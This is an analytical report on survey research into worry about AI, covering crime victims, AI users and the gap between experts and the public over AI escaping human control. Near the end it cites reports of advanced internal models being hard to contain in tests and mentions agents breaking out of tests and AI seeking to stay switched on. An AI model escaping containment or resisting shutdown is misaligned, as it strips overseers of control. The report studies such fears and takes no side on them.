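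Hacking victims were also clearly more fearful than fraud victims. The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain the difference, since one statement was about break-ins and another was about goods that never arrive. Hacking victims may be more fearful because they don't know who got in or what was taken, while people who paid for a missing parcel know what they lost and which seller to avoid.

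Guedes, Martins and Moreira (2025), in *Explaining fear of cybercrime*, surveyed 726 people in Portugal and found that economic insecurity was the main driver of fear of online fraud, identity theft and malware. It mattered less for fear of cyberbullying and cyberstalking, which depended more on fear of being bullied or stalked offline. Averaging all these fears into one score will dilute any rise in fear of the particular crime a person has suffered.

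People can also worry more about one crime than about another that is about as common. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans worried at least occasionally about identity theft and 57% about scams, although similar shares had experienced each. Gallup suggests that people may expect identity theft to have worse consequences.

### Worry about AI-enabled crime in Australia

The closest large survey on AI is from the Australian Institute of Criminology. In *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026) analysed answers from 6,292 Australian internet users, collected in July and August 2024. They found that 51.5% were worried about AI being used to cause them harm, and 49.7% were worried about becoming victims of a crime involving AI. Only 18.7% thought they were likely to become victims within 12 months. As with the Chinese students,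 many more people were worried than expected to become victims soon. Some of the difference is due to the time limit, because people can also worry about crimes that may be years away.

The survey also asked about 18 misuses of AI, from password cracking to fake videos of politicians. Among people aged 25 to 49, those with children at home were more likely than those without to expect four of these to affect them or someone they knew: location tracking, adults posing as children to groom a child, fake identities that lure people into forced labour or sexual exploitation, and AI-generated sexual images of children. Parents were also more likely to think these four misuses were common in Australia. The gaps were between 5 and 10 percentage points. Voce and colleagues report no such gaps for the other 14 misuses, which suggests that parents worry more about particular threats to their children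 than about AI crime in general.

Voce and colleagues do not compare past victims with other people, so their results cannot show whether victims worry more. The data for that comparison probably exist, because the AI questions were added to the annual Australian Cybercrime Survey, in which one in five respondents said someone had compromised their financial accounts in the previous year. At that rate, about 1,250 of the 6,292 respondents would be victims, enough to measure the difference in worry between victims and non-victims to within about three percentage points. For online stalking or harassment, which 2.9% reported, the margin of error would be about seven points.

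Differences by age provide indirect evidence. For nearly all of the AI misuses on which Australian age groups clearly differed, people aged 18 to 34 were the least likely to expect the misuse to affect them or someone they knew. Yet in *Cybercrime victimisation among older adults*, an analysis of 35,069 computer users in England and Wales, people aged 16 to 24 were the most likely to have been victims of cybercrime and people aged 75 and over the least likely. If victimization were the main source of worry, the young should worry most. But victims aged 75 and over were more likely than the youngest victims to have lost money, and in Hong Kong extra fear was associated specifically with losing money. Older people's worry may therefore reflect how much a crime would cost them, even if it is less likely to happen.

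### Victims of deepfakes and AI scams

Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or recordings made with AI, often of real people. Their victims would be the obvious group to compare with everyone else, because AI has already harmed them, but they are hard to study because there are so few. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that 2.2%, or around 350, had been victims of deepfake pornography. Among the 1,651 Australians, 3.7% were victims, or about 61 people. A comparison between them and the other Australians would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

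The review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* calls research on patterns of deepfake victimization scant. In October 2026, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues wrote in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that few studies had yet examined whether sexualized deepfakes cause distinct harms, let alone whether they change victims' views of AI.

But experience can't be the main source of the fear, because the fear is far more common. Sippy, Enock and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults for *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). Only 9% said they had encountered a deepfake that imitated someone they knew to commit fraud, but 60.7% were somewhat or very fearful of becoming a target of deepfake fraud. Even if everyone in the 9% was fearful, they would make up only 15% of the fearful group. Some of the others may have encountered a deepfake without noticing it or experienced ordinary fraud, but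 most must have got their fear elsewhere, such as from the news.

Men were more likely than women to have encountered deepfake pornography, but women were much more likely to fear becoming a target of it. This difference is not that surprising, because most encounters are presumably with images of somebody else. Sippy and colleagues did not test whether people who had encountered deepfakes were more fearful.

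In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people who had experienced deepfake scams. Before the scams, most had associated deepfakes with entertainment and underestimated the danger. This is a small sign that victims' worry can follow the crime, although people who have just fallen for a scam may remember themselves as more naive than they were.

### Discrimination and expectations of AI

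Discrimination isn't always a crime, but it is a comparable harm, and here a direct comparison with views on AI does exist. The World Risk Poll, a global survey by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. It also asked whether they had ever experienced discrimination because of their skin colour, ethnic group or gender. The figures appear to come from the poll's 2021 round, before the release of ChatGPT. The World Risk Poll's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* gives these global results:

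| Expectation of AI | Had experienced discrimination | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly harm | 35% | 32% |
| Mostly help | 35% | 33% |
| No opinion or don't know | 27% | 32% |

Globally, people who had experienced discrimination were three percentage points more likely to expect harm from AI and two points more likely to expect help. Among people who chose either help or harm, 50% of those who had experienced discrimination expected harm, compared with 49% of those who hadn't. People who had experienced discrimination were therefore more likely to have an opinion about AI, but their opinions were only slightly more negative.

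In 16 countries, however, people who had experienced discrimination were at least 10 points more likely to expect harm than those who had not. The shares were 26% versus 14% in Norway, 26% versus 15% in Denmark and 21% versus 11% in Sweden, all countries where people are generally optimistic about AI. The other 13 include Afghanistan, Peru, Turkey and South Africa. Since the global gap is only three points, the gap must be small or reversed in many other countries. Chance will also have inflated some of the 16 gaps, because they were selected for being large.

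These comparisons are also not adjusted for other traits. One of the questions was about gender discrimination, which women probably report more often than men, and women tend to be warier of AI anyway. Some of the gap in the 16 countries may therefore be a difference between women and men.

The World Risk Poll's commentary suggests that people who have experienced discrimination may feel threatened as they learn that AI systems can discriminate too. This is plausible, but it would be a fear of biased software, such as hiring software. A system can be biased while its owner fully controls it and nobody intends harm, so the poll provides little evidence about fear of a takeover, or even of misuse.

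The same poll found a clearer pattern for worry about personal data. Among internet users, 42% of those with no experience of discrimination were very worried about theft of their personal information online, compared with 46% of those who had experienced one form of discrimination and 54% of those who had experienced two or more. Past mistreatment seems more closely linked to fear of what people might do than to pessimism about AI.

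### Experience, temperament or exposure?

If victims do worry more about AI, the crime may have caused this, they may already have been anxious people, or they may spend more time in places where crime happens. These explanations lead to different expectations about fear of losing control of AI.

The best evidence for learning comes from studies that survey the same people repeatedly. *Criminal victimization and crime risk perception* (2013) followed 2,008 Italians through four surveys between October 2002 and January 2007. Becoming a victim, directly or indirectly, was associated with an increase in perceived risk of crime. A steadily anxious temperament would have raised a person's answers in every survey, so it cannot easily explain a rise between surveys. However, the study measured perceived risk, and the result may not hold for fear.

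Studies of this kind also find that people who later become victims of violence tend to be more fearful than others already, perhaps because they know they live in rougher neighbourhoods. The fear that a crime adds is usually modest and often fades within a year or two. When people are surveyed only once, their earlier fear can't be separated from the fear the crime caused, so victimization looks more important than it is. A disposition such as victim sensitivity, the readiness to notice and resent unfair treatment, could also make people more likely to report past wrongs and more suspicious of AI.

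Guedes and colleagues found that fear of offline crime strongly predicted fear of both kinds of online crime, which also fits the view that some people are more fearful in general. But a frightening experience offline could produce the same pattern.

Greater exposure is the weakest of the three explanations. Voce and colleagues cite research showing that people who use online platforms more often are more likely to become victims of cybercrime. This could explain why victims are more afraid only if heavy users were also more afraid, but the evidence suggests they are less afraid. Dutch smartphone owners scored 0.12 points lower on fear than comparable people without one, and Australians who used more than three AI apps were less worried about AI crime than those who used fewer. Victims' greater exposure should therefore lower their fear, so simply comparing them with non-victims may underestimate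 the effect of the crime itself.

Fear can also hide the link by keeping people away from danger. Brands and van Wilsem estimated that the most fearful people were up to 35 percentage points less likely to shop online than the least fearful. Someone who never shops online won't lose money to a fake shop, so some of the most fearful people will have no victimization to report.

### Does the worry reach fear of a takeover?

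None of these studies measured fear of AI escaping human control. The Australian and British surveys asked about people using AI to commit crimes, and the World Risk Poll asked about harm in general. We can only work out what each explanation predicts about that fear.

The Clearer Thinking survey, with its average correlation of 0.48 between concerns, pointed to a general level of worry about AI. Call this level G, and suppose that concern about misuse (M) and concern about loss of control (C) each depend on G and on something specific to that concern:

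$$M = 0.69\,G + e_M, \qquad C = 0.69\,G + e_C$$

All three are in standard deviations, and 0.69 is the square root of 0.48, so the correlation between M and C is 0.48. If a crime makes a person more worried in general, G rises, and M and C rise by the same amount. If it only makes the person worry more about similar crimes, e<sub>M</sub> rises and C doesn't change. We can't tell these two cases apart from a survey that measures only M. The correlation of 0.48 isn't enough either, because it describes how concerns vary together across the population, and a crime may not change them together.

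The available evidence leans towards a specific effect, in which victims mainly become more afraid of threats similar to the crime they suffered. Fear among Dutch victims depended heavily on the type of crime, and Australian parents worried more about a few particular threats. Discrimination was much more clearly associated with fear of data theft than with pessimism about AI. If victims worry more mostly because of what they learned from the crime, that probably raises their fear of AI being misused. An anxious temperament would be more likely to raise fear of both misuse and losing control to AI, but then the crime would not be the cause.

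A survey could test this fairly cheaply by asking the same people about past crimes, misuse of AI and loss of control over it. If a fifth of respondents were victims, and victims were 0.1 standard deviations more concerned about losing control than non-victims, a survey of about 4,900 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Australian survey, with 6,292 respondents, would have been large enough, but it didn't ask about AI acting outside human control.

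## Does using or knowing about AI reduce worry?

People who use AI often are much less pessimistic about it than people who never do, but it is unclear whether using AI causes the difference. Knowledge of AI has a weaker and less consistent link with worry. Surveys sometimes combine use and knowledge as "familiarity", although someone may use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, or know how it works without ever having used one. People can also misjudge how much they know, so self-rated knowledge may not match test scores.

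### Frequent users

For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the American survey organisation NORC in November 2025 asked a representative sample of 1,090 adults how often they used AI in their personal lives, whether they trusted the information it gave them, and whether it would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Society will get worse | Society will get better | Some or a lot of trust in AI information |
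|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 31% | 66% | 80% |
| Weekly | 16% | 47% | 50% | 73% |
| Occasional | 26% | 63% | 30% | 56% |
| Never | 38% | 65% | 19% | 20% |

In one poll, daily AI users were 34 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect AI to make society worse. The gap between women and men was 10 points.

Occasional users were almost as pessimistic about AI as people who never used it, but nearly three times as likely to trust the information it provides. So people can trust a chatbot's answers and still expect AI to do harm. This distinction is relevant to fear of losing control because an AI system that gives reliable answers could still be dangerous if it acted on its own.

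NORC's figures don't adjust for age or education. When Palm and colleagues adjusted for education, sex and several beliefs, users of AI writing tools were still slightly less concerned and much more supportive of developing AI. Users seem to see much more benefit in AI but only slightly less danger. They also may not want fewer precautions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites an Ipsos survey in which AI users supported measures such as security testing before release more than non-users did.

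None of these questions was about loss of control. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes a little closer, with a question about whether AI systems that have experiences of their own would be more dangerous to humanity than systems that don't. People who used generative AI more often were less likely to agree, with age, sex, religiosity and politics held fixed. But a frequent user could disagree and still consider both kinds dangerous. Heavy users of AI apps in Australia were also less worried about AI crime, but that is a worry about misuse rather than loss of control.

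A wider search turns up little more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people with more exposure to AI consistently trusted it more. The studies barely covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Most of this research is therefore about tools such as medical software and driverless cars, which few people expect to take control of society.

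### Feeling knowledgeable

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate the risk and benefit of things AI might do within a decade. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from 71, ranging from AI being humorous to AI seeing humans as a threat. The team also measured "AI readiness", or how well people think they understand and can handle AI. People with higher readiness tended to see slightly less risk (r = -0.175) and somewhat more benefit (r = 0.274). Readiness explained about 3% of the variance in perceived risk and 7.5% in perceived benefit.

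Some of the link with risk is really a link with age. Older people rated AI as riskier (r = 0.197) and themselves as less ready for it (r = -0.250). A partial correlation estimates what would be left among people of the same age:

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{-0.175 - (0.197)(-0.250)}{\sqrt{(1-0.197^2)(1-0.250^2)}} \approx -0.13$$

The correlation of -0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variance in perceived risk. The Clearer Thinking survey found no significant link between self-rated knowledge and concern, but a survey of its size would fail to detect a correlation that small about a quarter of the time, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

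A British YouGov poll from May 2023 helps explain why other findings on self-rated knowledge disagree. Dreksler and colleagues report how optimism and pessimism about AI varied with how well people said they understood the issues. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Claimed understanding | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimists among those with either view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 43% | 52% |
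| A fair amount | 27% | 37% | 58% |
| Not very much | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| None at all | 5% | 28% | 85% |

People who claimed to understand more about AI were more likely to be optimistic and also more likely to be pessimistic, because far fewer of them were neutral or undecided. Whether knowledge appears to go with more or less worry therefore depends on whether people without a clear view are counted. When they are, 43% of those who claimed more understanding were pessimistic, compared with 28% of those who claimed less. When they are left out, the shares are 52% and 85%.

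Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people who learn about AI are somewhat more likely to move from neutrality to optimism than to pessimism. The poll results are consistent with this, but respondents answered only once, and those who were already enthusiastic may have read more about AI.

### Tested knowledge and particular risks

Few surveys test what people know about AI. Dreksler and colleagues describe one that did, by Gillespie and colleagues (2023). In that survey, people with more knowledge, both self-rated and tested, saw more benefits in AI. People who felt they knew where AI is used also saw somewhat more risk, though that link was much weaker. Far too little of this research exists to say whether tested knowledge predicts fear of losing control.

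Which uses of AI people know about may matter more than how much they know. In a British survey of over 4,000 adults in late 2022, people who were more aware of AI's use in facial recognition were less likely to think that its benefits outweighed the concerns. People who were more aware of targeted advertising on social media were also more concerned about it. But people who were more aware of AI in science, education, healthcare and robotics took a more favourable view of those uses. Similarly, in an American study, people who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of driverless cars, AI surgery and AI cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons.

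Better-informed people can be more optimistic about AI overall and more concerned about particular uses, because what they know differs from one use to another. Knowing about facial recognition largely means knowing about surveillance, while knowing about medical AI may mean knowing that it can find tumours. By the same reasoning, someone who has read about AI agents breaking out of tests might fear loss of control more than someone who knows AI from writing emails. A general question about knowledge would put them in the same group if both called themselves knowledgeable.

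### Does use reassure people, or does worry keep them away?

NORC's report suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. This is plausible, but the figures could also arise solely because worried people avoid AI. Suppose that using AI never changes anyone's mind, that half of the population is worried about it, and that 30% of worried people use it, compared with 70% of everyone else. Then 30% of users and 70% of non-users would be worried, a slightly larger gap than NORC's.

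Some people who are wary of AI avoid using it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and 51% said they never used chatbots. Of these non-users, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason and 45% gave distrust of the answers, while only 29% said they didn't know how to use them. A tracking survey by the University of South Carolina also found that non-users named distrust, rather than cost or complexity, as the main barrier.

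The most common major reason in the Pew survey, though, was lack of interest (60%), which need not involve worry. None of the five reasons the survey listed was about harm to society or loss of control. The survey therefore supports the view that worry reduces use, but only for worry about privacy and accuracy.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* looked for evidence of cause and effect in British surveys from 2023 and 2024. The surveys questioned different people each year, so the researchers matched respondents from 2023 with demographically similar respondents from 2024. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a larger rise in use, especially among women. This again fits the idea that attitudes affect use. But two people of the same age, sex and education can differ in many other ways, and people may have become more optimistic because they had come to like chatbots.

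### Why worry can grow along with use

The public has become more worried as AI has spread, contrary to what one might expect if use reassured people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the question changed slightly. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over the same two years. Yet the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. YouGov found that the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025.

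This evidence against the idea that using AI reassures people is weaker than it looks. Between April and November 2025, the share of NORC's respondents who used AI daily rose from about 15% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. If use caused the whole gap in pessimism between NORC's groups, and people who moved into a group took on its November level of pessimism, the spread of AI would have lowered pessimism in the whole population by only about three percentage points. A few months of bad news could easily outweigh an effect that small.

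Young adults are harder to reconcile with the theory that using AI reassures people. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. But 48% of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In another series of Pew surveys, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. Young users may still be calmer than young non-users, but widespread use hasn't stopped this generation's worry from growing, perhaps because young people have more of their working lives ahead of them.

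### Studies that follow the same people

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can do better. It can compare each person with their own average instead of with other people. For person i in survey round t, a simple model is

$$C_{i,t+1} = a_i + b\,(U_{i,t} - \bar{U}_i) + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here C is concern, U is use of AI, Ū<sub>i</sub> is the person's average use across all rounds, and e is what the model leaves unexplained. The term a<sub>i</sub> captures everything stable about the person, such as an anxious temperament. A negative b means that people are less concerned than usual after using AI more than usual. To test whether concern also leads people to use AI less, researchers can predict later use from earlier concern.

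*From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) describes an American panel close to this design, with six rounds from late 2024 to mid-2025. The analysis tests whether people come to trust their favourite AI system more after finding it more useful or less creepy than they usually do. But the outline lists anxiety only among the final round's outcomes, so the panel is better suited to explaining trust than worry. The panel also shrank from 1,007 people to 434, and people who had come to dislike AI may have been the most likely to leave. *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI* (Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues) followed American employees through three rounds, but it also studied trust.

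*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked the attitudes of 114 people for over a year, during which their self-rated dependence on AI rose. Their negative attitudes rose slightly at first, from 3.45 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, and then fell to 3.17. Their positive attitudes also fell overall, from 3.84 to 3.65. AI seems to have become ordinary to them, so that they felt less strongly about it either way. If use had simply reassured them, their positive attitudes should have held steady or risen. However, the sample is small, and these averages don't show whether negative attitudes fell most among the people who became most dependent.

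Researchers should be able to run a larger test with data from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed a panel of about 1,300 Americans in early 2026 and again that summer, with 93% retention. The center recorded whether they were non-users, light users or heavy users of AI, so researchers could check whether people who took up AI between the two rounds became less worried than people who didn't. Experiments that assign chatbot use at random would show more firmly whether using AI reduces worry or less worried people are more likely to use AI.

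### Does experience at work matter?

Many people now encounter AI at work, where they may have no choice about using it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% eleven months earlier. The poll put this question only to people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Surveying those people would be the best way to test whether being replaced by AI also makes people fear losing control of it.

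In 2025, YouGov's figure for concern about human extinction rose, while the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell. Different people could account for the two trends, but the trends make it less likely that worry about one's job is the main cause of worry about human extinction.

*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) measured job-related threats and loss of control separately in a survey of about 2,050 employees. In North America, threat from changes to work averaged 3.27, compared with 2.78 for threat to skills and 2.22 for loss of control. An employee's level in the organisation accounted for only 1% of the differences in perceived loss of control, and years of experience had no significant link with it. The survey measured loss of control over AI in a person's own job, and employees who feel this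 may not fear an AI takeover.

Having worked in the technology industry makes little difference either. In another YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. They were also more likely to be unconcerned (51% versus 45%), because fewer were unsure. But the question covered any technology, including nuclear weapons.

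Workplaces that require everyone to use AI could help show whether using it reassures people, because worried employees can't simply avoid it. If their fear of losing control to AI then fell more than that of similar employees without the requirement, use would be the likely reason. Researchers would need to ask about job loss separately, since the same requirement might ease employees' fear of losing control while convincing them that they were training AI to replace them.

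## Do technical experts worry more than the public?

Technical experts are, on average, less likely than the public to expect AI to escape human control, much as frequent users are less pessimistic about AI than people who never use it. But experts disagree widely, and all the surveys comparing them with the public predate 2026. Since then, employees of the leading AI companies have reportedly come to fear that their strongest models are not safe enough to release.

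### The same questions for both groups

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison. It compares the 1,100 Germans from the team's 2024 study with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, who each rated 15 of the 71 statements from that study. Both groups rated how likely each statement was to come true within ten years and how much of a risk it would be to them personally. The table gives average ratings from -100 to +100.

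| In 10 years, AI … | Expected: experts | Expected: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | -24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys humanity | -76 | -20 | +31 | +42 |
| considers humans as a threat | -47 | -12 | +23 | +39 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | +65 | +67 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +46 | +49 |
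| Average of all 71 statements | +25 | +13 | +19 | +35 |

Experts generally expected more from AI than the public did, but they thought the developments closest to a takeover were less likely. The public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI, while experts leaned against it. The 42-point gap is about one step on the six-point answer scale.

Only about 25 experts rated each statement. If their answers about loss of control varied as much as expert answers in general, the gap in perceived likelihood is larger than its margin of error of about ±28 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13-point gap in perceived risk could easily be due to chance. Experts and the public therefore seem to disagree about whether people will lose control of AI, but it is unclear whether they disagree about how bad that would be.

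American data show the same pattern. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI researchers from around the world and 396 registered US voters. Participants rated the chance of 18 scenarios happening "in the next decade or two", from 0 to 100%, and the impact of each, from negligible to catastrophic. The scenarios ranged from monopolies and biased hiring to terrorist attacks. Three were existential: an AI that overthrows the world's governments and rules against most people's wishes, the collapse of civilisation, and human extinction.

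Voters and experts both thought the existential scenarios were less likely than the others but more damaging. Voters gave the existential ones higher probabilities than experts did (β = 0.656, standard error 0.171). This gap was about twice the average across all 18 scenarios (0.306), so voters' greater pessimism about AI in general doesn't fully explain it.

The unit of the 0.656 is unclear. The researchers analysed the ratings with beta regression, a method for percentages that normally works in log-odds. If the figure is in log-odds, the odds voters gave were 1.9 times those experts gave, so if experts put a scenario at 10%, voters would put it at about 18%. If it is in standard deviations, a randomly chosen voter would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen expert about 68% of the time. The gap is substantial either way. But only the scenario in which an AI takes over government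 is plainly about loss of control. The extinction question, like those in the 2026 polls, does not specify the cause.

The largest comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, over the following weeks, 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences.

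| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm to humans from AI within 20 years is extremely or very likely | 20% | 35% |
| Such harm is unlikely | 46% | 18% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| The same, about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| The same, about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| The same, about job losses | 25% | 56% |

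Experts were as concerned as the public about false information and bias, but much less concerned about jobs. The item on major harm comes closest to loss of control, though it could equally cover misuse. It measures perceived likelihood rather than concern, as do the expectation ratings in Germany and the first slider in the American study. These surveys may therefore exaggerate how much calmer experts are than the public.

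McClain and colleagues found that 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI. The gender mix of the two groups explains little of this gap. Women were more often concerned than men in both groups, and the published figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half of them had been women, the experts' share would still have been only about 18%.

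### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" fell under existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). One researcher wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and blamed the people who deploy far simpler systems for their own benefit.

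O'Donovan and colleagues take the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. But the figure understates worry about loss of control, because they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may have fallen into more than one. That is still well below the combined share for malicious and inappropriate use. In a Quinnipiac poll that made Americans choose, respondents also named harm by people more often than harm by autonomous AI. Neither result includes people who fear losing control but fear something else more.

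### How far apart researchers' estimates are

The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from a 2023 survey, for which Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. A random subset of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

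Researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. So roughly one researcher in twenty put the risk at 70% or more, and these high answers pull the mean far above the median. The median alone is a poor summary of the field because it leaves out this spread.

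These figures are outdated, since they came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents were in wide use. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results had not appeared by October 2025.

AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the 2023 and 2024 surveys respectively, have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure they are. AI Impacts replies that even rough guesses disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that the 2024 survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan's team gives a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses are 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited.

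Both objections have some merit. The probabilities are weak evidence about what will happen, but they are useful for studying who worries because they show that people with similar training can hold almost opposite views.

### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

One possible reason is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this on 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising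 systems more capable than their supervisors.

About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The more familiar they were with the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (r = -0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

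Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But a few professional safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that the risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Every average published for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, so there were probably only seven of them, about 8% of those who finished the survey. The correlation that such a subgroup creates by itself is roughly

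$$r \approx p(1-p)\,d_F\,d_O$$

Here p is the subgroup's share of the sample, and d<sub>F</sub> and d<sub>O</sub> are its differences from everyone else, in standard deviations, on familiarity and on the belief that the risks are overstated. Based on the published averages, d<sub>O</sub> is about -1.4. If the safety researchers were two standard deviations more familiar with the idea than the others, which is plausible for people who work on it, r would be 0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × (-1.4), or about -0.21. In that case, familiarity might make hardly any difference among the other researchers.

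In the 2023 survey, Grace's team also asked people how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. If unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, these people should have given lower estimates, although thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its technical terms.

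Beliefs about how capable AI will become are a more promising explanation. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't were more likely to worry about hype (10% versus 2%). Someone who thinks AI will remain a limited tool has little reason to fear that it will overpower anyone. But most people who thought general intelligence inevitable still named another worry, so this belief is far from enough to make loss of control a researcher's main fear.

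Experts' views also vary somewhat by employer. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of experts in private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 55% of those at universities. The gap was wider on trust in companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. Researchers in firms were also more likely to tell O'Donovan's team that the public worries too much. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be chance.

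Differences between women and men in the field depend on the question. Among Pew's experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. According to AI Impacts, women in the 2023 survey generally expected less extreme outcomes than men did, both good and bad. As in the general public, women are warier of AI than men but don't seem clearly more afraid of a takeover.

### Fear inside the leading companies

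Few of these experts worked on the most advanced models. In O'Donovan's sample, 77% were at universities or research organisations. In November 2026, however, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

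This is fear of losing control in the strict sense, and it concerns existing systems rather than possible future ones. But the anonymous accounts don't come from a representative sample. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and frightened employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. The report therefore can't show that lab employees worry more than academics, but it does show that working closely with advanced AI doesn't reassure everyone.

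According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have publicly mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. This range is above the median researcher's estimate of 5% in 2023 but includes the researchers' mean of 16.2%.

### Why do experts and the public differ?

Financial interest is probably not the main reason experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. People who earn their living from AI have a reason to play down its dangers, but university experts are nearly as optimistic as experts in companies. In Pew's survey, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts. Academics can also have a stake in AI through grants, consulting and future jobs, but it is usually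 smaller.

The richest people in the field don't consistently deny the danger either, as the estimates of the three company heads show. Cynics can reply that warning about AI's power is also good advertising for it. Moreira and colleagues found that the billionaires among *Time*'s influential figures in AI shared fewer of the public's views than the other figures did. But there were only 11 billionaires, and the team took their views from interviews tailored to each person, while members of the public answered set questions.

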